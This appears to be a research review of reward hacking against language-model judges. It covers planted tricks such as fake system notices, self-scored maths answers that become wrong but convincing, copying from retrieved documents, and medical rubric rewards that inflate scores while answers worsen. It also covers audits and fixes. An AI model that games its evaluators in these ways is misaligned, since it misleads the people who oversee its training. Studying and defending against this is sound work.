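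The 12 successful predictions are not fully independent, because the runs share only three starting policies. The planting also limits what they show about ordinary training, since about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs were tricks. The three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation, and in a separate unplanted run against the fine-tuned judge, the policy produced a trick answer only 5 times in 76,800. The experiments show which available trick a policy will pick up first, but not how an ordinary policy comes to produce a trick often enough to pick it up. The 7-billion-parameter policies in the two earlier studies did so without any planting.

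All the evidence comes from one small policy answering problems with whole-number answers. The method covers only patterns that someone has already listed, and it ignores any response containing real mathematical work, though such responses can also fool judges. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found that policies trained against judges without reference answers learned to write fluent wrong solutions.

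### Why hard prompts matter

The policy never exploited a judge on easy problems, even though some patterns on those problems had exposures as high as 9.4. Before training, the policy had solved each easy problem in five to seven of eight attempts and each hard problem in one or two.

Part of the explanation is that GRPO gives an accepted answer a larger advantage when the judge accepts fewer of the others in its group. Lyu and colleagues calculate the spread with the usual correction for a small sample, dividing by 7 instead of 8, which makes the advantages slightly smaller. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers, each accepted answer's advantage is

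(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

If the judge accepts only the trick out of eight answers, q is 1/8 and the trick's advantage is about 2.5. If the judge accepts seven of the eight, including the trick, each accepted answer has an advantage of only about 0.35. The same trick therefore gets seven times as much reinforcement when all seven honest attempts in its group fail as when six of them pass.

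The average difference in the experiments was smaller. Early in training, the three core judges that could be fooled accepted 19–23% of answers on hard problems and 61–67% on easy ones. At those rates, an accepted trick gets about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one.

This alone would only slow exploitation on easy problems, but rejected attempts at a trick also receive negative advantages. Averaged over all attempts, a trick is reinforced only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. The policy therefore usually has little to gain by cheating on easy problems. The judge accepts the "algorithms" claim 61% of the time, which is far above average when it accepts 21% of answers overall. When it accepts 64% overall, the claim does slightly worse than average, and training makes it less common.

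Lyu and colleagues also tested a score that subtracts the judge's overall acceptance rate from a pattern's false-positive rate. They calculated how often each score ranked a pattern that the policy exploited above one that it did not, which was 99.3% for the new score, 97.4% for exposure and 93.7% for the false-positive rate alone. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain all of the difference between them.

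### Predictions recorded before training

The researchers recorded predictions in advance for ten more runs. Six used new starting policies with only two planted patterns, which made up 3–3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose each pair so that exposure would favour one pattern, while either the false-positive rate or the policy's initial frequency favoured the other. The table shows one run for each of the three pairs.

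| Judge | Pattern | Share of answers (%) | False-positive rate (%) | Exposure | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | "Algorithms" claim | 2.13 | 61 | 3.33 | Step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | "Theorems" claim | 0.59 | 90 | 1.35 | None |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.46 | 69 | 4.33 | Step 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.66 | 86 | 1.46 | Step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | "Theorems" claim | 1.40 | 90 | 3.23 | Step 60 |
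| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Fake system notice | 1.87 | 30 | 1.43 | None |

Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first in all six runs. Each onset also fell within its predicted range, but the ranges were wide. For the first run in the table, the range was steps 44 to 153, with a central estimate of 82. All six onsets came before their central estimates. The researchers had also chosen clear cases, training a policy only if its highest exposure was at least 1.3 times the next highest. They abandoned another pair because sampling error could easily have reversed the prediction.

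The other four runs repeated main runs with one pattern blocked by a rule, as a developer might do after discovering a trick. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in three of these runs, while the false-positive rate did so in none. In the fourth run, exposure predicted a fake system notice, which the judge accepted on 30% of problems. The judge was accepting 26% of all answers by then, so the notice had little advantage over an honest attempt, and the policy exploited a different pattern.

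In two runs, the researchers blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first in the original run. The policy began exploiting another pattern only 10 steps later than in the original run in one case, and 20 steps later in the other.

### Later takeovers

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it cannot predict what happens after the first pattern has spread. In the second pair in the table, the policy exploited "{" first. Ten steps later, it also began exploiting "Thought process:", which had replaced "{" by the end of training. In all six runs where the policy later began exploiting a second pattern, that pattern had a higher false-positive rate than the first.

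The same comparison with the group average explains this. At the start, the judge accepts about a fifth of all answers, so both tricks score above average, and the more frequent one is rewarded more often. Once most groups consist largely of "{", the average approaches the judge's acceptance rate for "{", which was 69% in the audit. Another "{" then has almost no advantage over the average, while "Thought process:", at 86%, still scores above it.

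A takeover also requires the policy to keep producing the second pattern. In the run with the "algorithms" and "theorems" claims, the judge accepted the "theorems" claim more often, but the policy had stopped writing it, so the "algorithms" claim remained dominant.

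## Answers judged without a reference: plausible errors that several judges accept

Most of the judges in the mathematics experiments compared answers with a reference. A reference-free judge is given only the question and the policy's answer, and must determine whether the answer is right. Such a judge lets developers train on questions without an answer key, and a model can even train on scores it gives its own answers. The errors that earn reward in such training often look like ordinary solutions, so they are harder to notice than a lone bracket.

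### Models that score their own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written responses to instructions and 1,630 examples of how to grade a response. They then ran two rounds of a loop.

1. A fixed language model writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each response out of five, three times over, and the average counts.
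4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt form a preference pair.
5. The model trains on the pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one and needs no separate reward model.

The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% before the loop to 15.4% and then 20.4%, but its mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve. The grading prompt may partly explain this, because its points are for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and none are explicitly for correctness. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) later had the model judge mathematical reasoning one step at a time.

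### An audit that the judge never sees

When the correct answers are known, a researcher can withhold them during training and use them to check the judge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, did this with GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. In the main runs, Qwen3-4B answered 128 training questions per round, four times each, and judged its own answers. Zhou then used DPO to train it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Two rounds involved only about a thousand answers.

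The check, which Zhou calls a hidden anchor, is a program that compares the policy's final answer with the correct number. Zhou did not give the result to the judge or use it in training. Zhou applied the check to 1,319 separate test questions.

Averaged over three training runs, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. Even if the judge accepted every correct answer, at least 78% of the answers it accepted by the end were wrong (1 − 20.2/93.8).

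The judge was already poor before training, when the same calculation gives at least 71%. Training then removed most of its remaining ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In one run, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%, while the share of correct answers it accepted stayed at 96%.

Accuracy was this low because Zhou had turned off the policy's extended reasoning and required a short structured answer. This was deliberate, to leave plenty of errors for training to exploit. The gap between the pass rate and accuracy is

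gap = (share of answers wrong × false-positive rate) − (share right × share of right answers rejected),

so it can never exceed the share of wrong answers. In the main runs it reached 0.74. When the policy could reason step by step, it started at 84% accuracy and the gap was only 0.09. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions on which the policy started at 89%, the judge's pass rate stayed slightly below the true rate.

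Training against a model judge can lower accuracy, so accuracy before training does not always cap the gap between pass rate and accuracy. Zhou also treats it as the cap, on the grounds that self-scoring leaves accuracy roughly unchanged. Wang used GRPO to train small policies on the same problems against fixed reference-free judges, and accuracy fell with the weaker judges. One policy started at 33% accuracy, which would cap the gap at 0.67. After training against a judge with 1 billion parameters, it had 2% accuracy and a pass rate of about 100%, a gap of 0.98.

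### Why the errors became more convincing

According to Zhou, a judge that sees a candidate answer scores how plausible it looks rather than whether it is correct. Training then reinforces whatever makes incorrect answers look plausible.

The preference pairs show how this could happen. At the starting rates, about 72% of accepted answers and 97% of rejected ones were wrong. If a question's answers were independent, roughly 70% of pairs would rank one wrong answer above another. Those pairs contain information only about which mistakes the judge accepts, not about how to get the sum right.

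To check that the answers had changed, Zhou had the original judge score wrong answers from before and after training. On a subset of 128 questions, the judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. The wrong answers it accepted had become shorter on average, so padding does not explain the rise. Zhou also ran a control that rewarded exact matches with the answer key instead of answers the judge approved. Accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap barely changed, which suggests that the cause was the judge's rewards and not DPO.

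These errors can be ordinary arithmetic mistakes. In one of Wang's examples, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy's solution works out all three numbers correctly but adds them up to 31 instead of 41. Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest judge in the main experiments, accepted the solution.

Self-scoring does not always have this result. When Zhou used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

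### Other judges and a panel of three

If the policy had only learned one judge's quirks, other judges should still have caught its errors. Zhou gave the answers from one run to judges that were not used in training. The last row of the table shows results for a strict panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, which accepts an answer only if all three do.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training (%) | Wrong answers accepted after (%) | Correct answers accepted after (%) |
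|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (training judge) | 65.1 | 90.6 | 96.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 | 56.8 | 65.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4 | 91.8 | 96.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 | 83.3 | 93.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 | 93.1 |
| Strict panel of three | 43.8 | 55.2 | 63.8 |

Every judge accepted more of the errors after training, so the deception transferred to all of them, but unevenly. Llama's acceptance rate rose by only 9 points, and Gemma already accepted three-quarters of the errors before training.

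In its best run, the panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers, barely fewer than Llama did alone, and rejected more than a third of the correct ones. It accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers over three runs.

Shared errors are only part of the reason. By the end of training, the three judges were individually so lenient that even if their errors had been independent, the panel would have accepted 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918, or 47%, of the wrong answers. Before training, independent errors would have given 24%, against an actual 44%, so the overlap between the judges' errors mattered more then. In another panel, which judged computer programs, the individual judges were stricter. All three accepted 16% of the wrong programs, about 2.4 times the rate that independent errors would give.

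Zhou's mathematical account of panels assumes that all the judges respond to one signal, plausibility. Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts half of the errors overall, so three independent judges would all accept 12.5%. But because these judges tend to accept the same answers, all three accept (0.9³ + 0.1³)/2, or 36.5%. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, all three accept 72.9%. A majority vote has the same weakness. Adding a judge that rejected exactly the errors the others found plausible would break the assumption and fix the problem, but Zhou's panel had no such judge.

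Training against the panel raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%, with no change in accuracy. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, went from accepting 56% of them to 85%.

Stronger judges did better in both sets of experiments but still weren't safe. In Wang's runs, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 47–54% of wrong answers after 100 steps, while the other judges accepted 76–99%.

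### A vote can also preserve a shared doubt

Judges can also agree in rejecting correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for an abstention, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the judge was more than 50% likely to accept the answer. With lenient judges, the models learned to answer every question. The researchers therefore made the judges stricter, in some runs until they accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

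One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, Llama 3.1 8B refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known before, although none of those questions had appeared in training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it had not forgotten most of them.

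A majority vote of five equally strict judges still removed 85% of these capitals for one model and 95% for the other. When one judge rejected a correct answer in this dataset, at least two of three others usually rejected it too.

This is a shared error in the reward more than a case of hacking, but it shows that when a model learns to avoid false rejections, the result is not always as harmless as dropping a mathematical format. Here the subject of the question triggered the false rejections, and the loss did not show in overall accuracy or abstention rates.

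### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's prompt already instructed the judge to solve each problem independently. With a stronger instruction to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain, the judge's false-positive rate was still 72% on the 128-question subset. The rate fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, even though the policy's answer was visible throughout.

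Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem worked equally well on the full test set. The judge accepted 97% of correct answers and about 1% of wrong ones. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems, so its false-positive rate should be at most about 7% if its solutions are independent.

Zhou concludes that seeing the answer had anchored the judge's verdict. But extra reasoning may explain part of the improvement. On the same 128 questions, Qwen3-4B was right about 30% of the time as the policy and 97% of the time as the judge that answered first, so the judge evidently had room to work out each problem, whereas the ordinary judge had to return a short structured verdict with the score first.

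The remedy also worked as a training reward. In three new runs, the judge that solved problems blind accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The new reward prevented the inflation, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics stayed roughly flat.

Having a judge try to solve the problem before grading doesn't help if the judge can't solve it. Zhou tested this without training, by generating 16 programs for each coding problem and picking the one the judge rated highest. Answering first cut the gap between the judge's pass rate and the unit-test pass rate from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge.

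Yue and Vance found that a model can grade its own answers by majority vote instead of judging them. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed on an answer, it became the key. Otherwise, only abstaining earned a reward. Training on this key scored within 0.2 points (out of 100) of training on the real one, and lost only about a tenth of the former-state capitals. It did worse where the model was confidently wrong, so choosing the cutoff still requires some labelled questions.

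Both methods compare answers that the model produced separately. This is easy when the answer is a number or a city, but two good essays on the same subject may have hardly a sentence in common.

### Copying from retrieved documents

Developers commonly use reference-free tools such as RAGAS to grade systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. RAGAS's "faithfulness" score measures whether the retrieved text supports the answer. *Automated Call for Action* (2026), which uses RAGAS to evaluate a tool for screening environmental violations, points out that an answer based on the wrong document can still count as faithful.

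*Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* (Nagori, 2026) trained question-answering policies with GRPO and a related method. The rewards were lexical scores, easily computed from the words in the text, that stood in for the judges' criteria; the judges' own verdicts were not used in training. Many policies learned to copy passages from the retrieved documents word for word. The study therefore shows that training on rough substitutes can produce answers that fool the judges. It does not show that a policy found the flaw by trial and error against them.

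A format penalty of a kind often used to prevent gaming increased the copying. Across six matched sets of runs, the copy rate was 0.99 with the penalty and 0.27 with only a cleaning step. The penalty may have blocked other ways of raising the score, leaving copying as the easiest.

In one group of policies, accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions with known yes, no or maybe answers, averaged 0.51 before training and 0.21 after. Random guessing among the three options would score about 0.33. Accuracy could fall below that because Nagori counted only answers that the policy stated itself, and copied text often replaced the answer. When a policy answered first and copied afterwards, the copying added clutter but left the answer intact.

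A reference-free judge would rate the copied text as highly faithful, because the document supports its own sentences. RAGAS also returned no faithfulness score for 28–41% of answers from the policies that copied most, compared with 4–7% for the untrained models. Its average therefore left out many of the answers that most needed checking.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports the direct test that Nagori's study lacks. Policies trained on an automatic faithfulness checker also learned to copy. A KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but the answers became shorter and less informative. Penalizing copying directly reduced it, but the policy then declined to answer 64.5% of the questions.

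### What known answers can reveal

An audit like Zhou's needs few labelled questions to detect a large failure. With 128 questions and an accuracy of 20%, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a gap of 60 points is unmistakable, but a change of 3 points could not be distinguished from sampling noise.

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), researchers used answers from four other models to adjust a judge's scores before training, so that they matched the real chance that an answer was correct. They then ran the same kind of audit, checking all 25,600 answers in each training run against a key that the judge had not seen. The judge's average score never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. This is evidence against concluding from Zhou's results that every judge that sees the answer first will fail.

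An answer key can also mislead. For one combination of policy and judge, Wang found that the accuracy of randomly sampled answers rose by 23 points in 50 steps, but accuracy hardly changed when the policy always chose its most probable next token. Training had made the policy give the answers it already favoured more consistently, which would look like a large improvement to anyone who checked only the sampled answers. Keys also contain errors. On one set of search-engine questions, Yue and Vance found that simple text matching rejected more than a third of the answers that a more careful check counted as right. GSM8K's whole-number answers largely avoid this problem.

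For a task with no known answers, such as story writing, nobody can compute the gap. A developer could include some mathematics questions in the training and audit those, but a judge that rejects false arithmetic may still overrate a dull story. Researchers can still look for visible damage. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that models trained on their own verdicts inserted stray non-English tokens into their stories, and it counts repeated phrases to detect another common form of hacking. Neither sign would reveal a fluent story that the judge overrated.

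## Medical and scientific answers graded against rubrics: weak judges and incomplete criteria

A medical question rarely has a single correct answer, but a good reply has parts that a judge can check one at a time. A rubric lists these parts as weighted criteria, and an answer's reward is the share of the total weight it earns. This reward can be wrong if the judge credits criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or if the rubric leaves out something important.

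### A reward made of weighted criteria

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, based on a reference answer. The reward is

reward = Σ wₖcₖ / Σ wₖ,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and cₖ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 otherwise. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria for avoiding a common mistake had a weight of 0.9.

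As an invented example, suppose someone asks whether their father, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, can take ibuprofen for a sore knee.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding | 1.0 |
| Suggests paracetamol and gives a maximum daily dose | 0.7 |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist before taking a new painkiller | 0.3 |
| Makes no false medical statement | 0.9 |

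An accurate answer that gives only the bleeding warning scores (1.0 + 0.9)/2.9, or 0.66. An accurate answer that meets the second and third criteria but omits the bleeding warning also scores 0.66, although the omission could be fatal.

Gunjal and colleagues reported early gains from training with rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, as the judge. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, their best medical policy scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on the judge's overall rating without a rubric. But GPT-4o-mini also graded this evaluation, so some of the gain could come from answers that it overrates. A gain of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions is more reliable evidence because those questions have an answer key.

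### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from the data company Scale AI, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used separate judges for training and evaluation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a dataset of criteria written by language models. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. The other training settings were the same.

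The reference judge was a panel of three models from different developers, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The reference reward used the same rubrics and weights as the training reward, but a criterion earned credit only if all three models accepted it.

Before training, the researchers compared each training judge with the panel's majority vote on the untrained model's answers to 1,000 prompts per subject.

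| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel (%) | Wrongly credited (%) | Wrongly rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

The last two columns are shares of all verdicts, since each row adds up to about 100, although the paper calls them false-positive and false-negative rates. The untrained model met only about 29% of the medical criteria by weight, so GPT-4o-mini credited roughly one in seven of those the panel considered unmet.

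The panel agrees with human experts about as closely as the strong training judge does. Mahmoud and colleagues tested all five models on about 3,200 expert labels per subject, using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. Panel members scored 79.4–81.3, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.1–80.2 and GPT-4o-mini scored 74.5–76.3.

Requiring all three panel members to agree hardly helped, with scores of 80.3–80.5. One reason may be that the members make the same mistakes, as Zhou's panel did. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine judges from seven model families, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth

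k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With φ = 0.391, the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. Three judges with the same correlation would be worth about 1.7. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Judging rubrics is a different task, so these numbers are only a rough guide to Scale AI's panel.

### How many of the new credits are wrong

As training raises the reward, some of the newly credited criteria reflect better answers and others reflect mistakes by the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues separate the two with an exploitation rate, which they compute every 25 training steps. It is the share, by weight, of the criteria newly credited by the training judge since the previous checkpoint that all three panel members reject. If the judge newly credits 40 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 16, the rate is 40%.

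| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies had the same problem. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts against GPT-4o-mini, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The rise may overstate how much worse the exploitation became. A criterion counts as newly credited if the judge accepts it after rejecting it at the previous checkpoint, even if the judge had also accepted it earlier. Once a policy stops improving, more of its new credits will come from borderline answers whose verdicts flip between checkpoints, and the panel may reject many of these credits.

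The reference reward avoids this problem because it counts everything the panel accepts. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, stayed near that level, and was 0.36 at step 450. The policy therefore improved under the weak judge at first, then stopped improving while the training judge's reward kept rising.

HealthBench provides a check with different rubrics and a different grader, GPT-4.1. On 1,000 of its conversations, the untrained model scored 21.4 out of 100. The policy trained against GPT-4o-mini peaked at 29.3 at step 200 and fell to 27.7 by step 450. The one trained against GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9 at step 350 and scored 31.6 at step 450. The paper reports that the first policy lost 25% of its gain after the peak, but its published scores give 19%. Each policy's scores come from a single training run, so the first policy's 1.6-point decline is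 less certain than the 3.9-point gap between the two policies at step 450.

### Three kinds of judge error

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each, and a smaller model sorted them into three kinds. The warfarin rubric can illustrate all three.

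- Part of a compound criterion met (36.0%): the answer suggests paracetamol but gives no maximum dose, and the judge credits the whole criterion.
- Unstated content credited (34.6%): the answer says only that ibuprofen and warfarin are a bad combination, and the judge infers the warning about bleeding.
- Loose topical match (29.4%): the answer says that people on warfarin need regular blood tests, and the judge accepts this as advice to ask a doctor before taking a new painkiller.

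The first kind occurred even though the grading prompt told the judge to reject a criterion if any part was missing.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. The researchers take this as a sign that the weaknesses are inherent in grading with rubrics. The method may also have made the mix look more uniform, since the same models diagnosed and sorted every case. The diagnosis prompt assumed that the training judge was wrong.

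Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested more directly whether judges credit content that an answer doesn't contain. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything needed to meet one criterion, leaving general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so 69.8% of the time. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted the general statements and kept the required content, the judges gave credit 93.1% and 95.0% of the time, respectively. If the deletions were complete, GPT-4o-mini's verdict depended little on whether the required content was there.

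In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it full credit.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap. It measures how much the policy's writing would change if the policy were given the rubric.

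1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts.
2. For each answer, take the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives each token, and average over the tokens.
3. Remove the rubric and calculate the same average for the same answer.
4. Subtract the average with the rubric from the average without it, then average the differences over all answers.

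If a typical answer has an average log-probability per token of −0.5 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.4. The rubric then makes each token about 1.5 times as probable (e^0.4), on a geometric average. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to satisfy the rubrics without seeing them. The negative of the gap estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy's output distributions with and without the rubric.

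Answers written with the rubric in view are hard to match. The untrained model's medical answers earned a reference reward of 0.75 when it could see the criteria. After training against GPT-4o-mini, the policy never exceeded 0.38 without seeing the criteria.

In all four runs, the gap correlated with the reference reward at 0.91–0.97. Two measures that both rise early in training will correlate anyway, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the reference reward's peak. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint, so it was not a useful warning in the runs with the weak judge. Longer answers don't explain the result, since the gap stalled in the runs where answers grew the most.

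Stopping at the gap's peak had a small practical benefit in these experiments. For the medical policies of three sizes trained against GPT-4o-mini, it gave up at most 0.13% in reference reward, compared with 0.45–1.81% for stopping when the training judge's reward peaked.

The signal also depends on how well the rubric describes quality. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, but by then judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model.

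### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final medical policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B with the untrained model on 500 prompts. A panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when grading with the rubric, but reportedly preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when comparing the answers without a rubric.

The table cited for the second figure excludes ties and gives 355 of 432 prompts, or 82%. The reported 78.4% equals 392 of all 500 prompts, so it probably includes ties in the total. Individually, the three judges preferred the untrained model on 73.0%, 72.4% and 68.0% of prompts. A majority vote amplifies a preference that judges share. If three independent judges each preferred one model 70% of the time, the majority would prefer it about 78% of the time. All of these counts show a clear preference for the untrained model,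 but a typical judge preferred it on closer to 70% of prompts than 80%.

The judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
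| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

These judges had no rubric for the prompt, but their instructions worked against long answers. Their scale for factual correctness counted false claims, so an answer twice as long with the same error rate would score lower. The instructions also said that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but different instructions might have produced a smaller preference.

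The effect was also much weaker on HealthBench questions, where the panel preferred the untrained model on 407 of the 718 prompts without ties (57%) and the overall rating fell by 0.24.

The overall rating fell less when the training judge was stronger. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 after training against GPT-4o-mini and by 0.95 after training against GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively.

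### Does the missing penalty explain it?

Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics put too much weight on what to include and too little on what to avoid. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the policy met more of the inclusion criteria (from 27.6% to 42.5%) and slightly fewer of the criteria for errors and unwanted content (from 51.6% to 49.6%). Its answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

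A RubricHub example shows how such criteria can encourage padding. The question asks for the typical age range of children with nursemaid's elbow, a common arm injury, and one sentence could answer it. The rubric has 16 criteria, including a separate section on the upper age limit, a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and two synonyms for the injury, each used at least twice. Another criterion is brevity. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) treats a rubric as open to gaming if most of its points reward "more" while relevance and correctness are only weakly specified.

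The evidence for this explanation is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. For a given prompt, answers that met more of the presence criteria were longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contained more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false was about the same (−0.01). This fits the explanation, since answers with more claims contain more errors, but there is no sign that the policy became more careless with each claim. Answers also met the correctness criteria slightly more often after training.

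Giving errors more weight was not enough to fix the problem in *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which used the same starting model and medical data. A standard rubric reward produced a policy that GPT-5.4 preferred to the untrained model on only 3.1% of prompts. Raising the weight of criteria about what to avoid increased this to 8.5%, and adding two general criteria, for necessity and factual correctness, gave 4.3%. A single yes-or-no criterion may be too coarse, since an answer that already contains one false claim loses no further reward by adding another.

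They had much more success with a reward that judged every sentence. Recall, R, is the usual weighted share of criteria met. Precision, P, is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. The basic version of the reward is

2PR / (P + R),

which is low if either part is low. An answer with a recall of 0.36 and a precision of 0.26 earns about 0.30. Cutting padding to reach a precision of 0.53, at the cost of a recall of 0.33, raises the reward to 0.41. GPT-5.4 preferred the resulting policy to the untrained model on 68.0% of RubricHub medical prompts and 74.1% of HealthBench prompts. Average length fell from 9,195 characters to 3,533.

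This supports the idea that the original reward penalized unnecessary or false content too lightly. The evidence is not fully independent, because the new reward measures qualities that the evaluation prompt also stresses. Rewarding a judge's overall preference did almost as well, at 65.4% and 71.6%, although the resulting answers met fewer of the rubric's criteria.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem partly to adding up points across criteria. When a policy trained on RubricHub's medical criteria, its score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria, which check whether an answer makes the right decision for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only "My baby has a fever", the policy wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician-written criteria for that case, one of which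 required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

Edits to the untrained model's answers showed that the incentive existed before training. Naming an item from the rubric without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. As in the warfarin example, a policy could make up for a missing warning with easier points.

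The researchers then kept the wording of every criterion but grouped the criteria so that a group earned points only if the answer met all of them. The physician-criteria score rose from 26.0 to 34.9. Asking the judge for one overall score based on the whole list gave 36.7. Changing how points are combined therefore helped, but it recovered only about a third of the loss. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 lost points. Adding up points is not always harmful, since in writing tasks the ordinary sum improved answers by 16.0 points on the comparable measure.

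Length is easier to penalise, and some HealthBench results now adjust for it. The formula for HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, subtracts 0.0000294 from a score between 0 and 1 for every character beyond 2,000, according to *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026). A 5,778-character answer would lose about 11 points out of 100. But shortening answers doesn't necessarily make them better. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cut answers by 42%, the physician-criteria score was still only 27.1.

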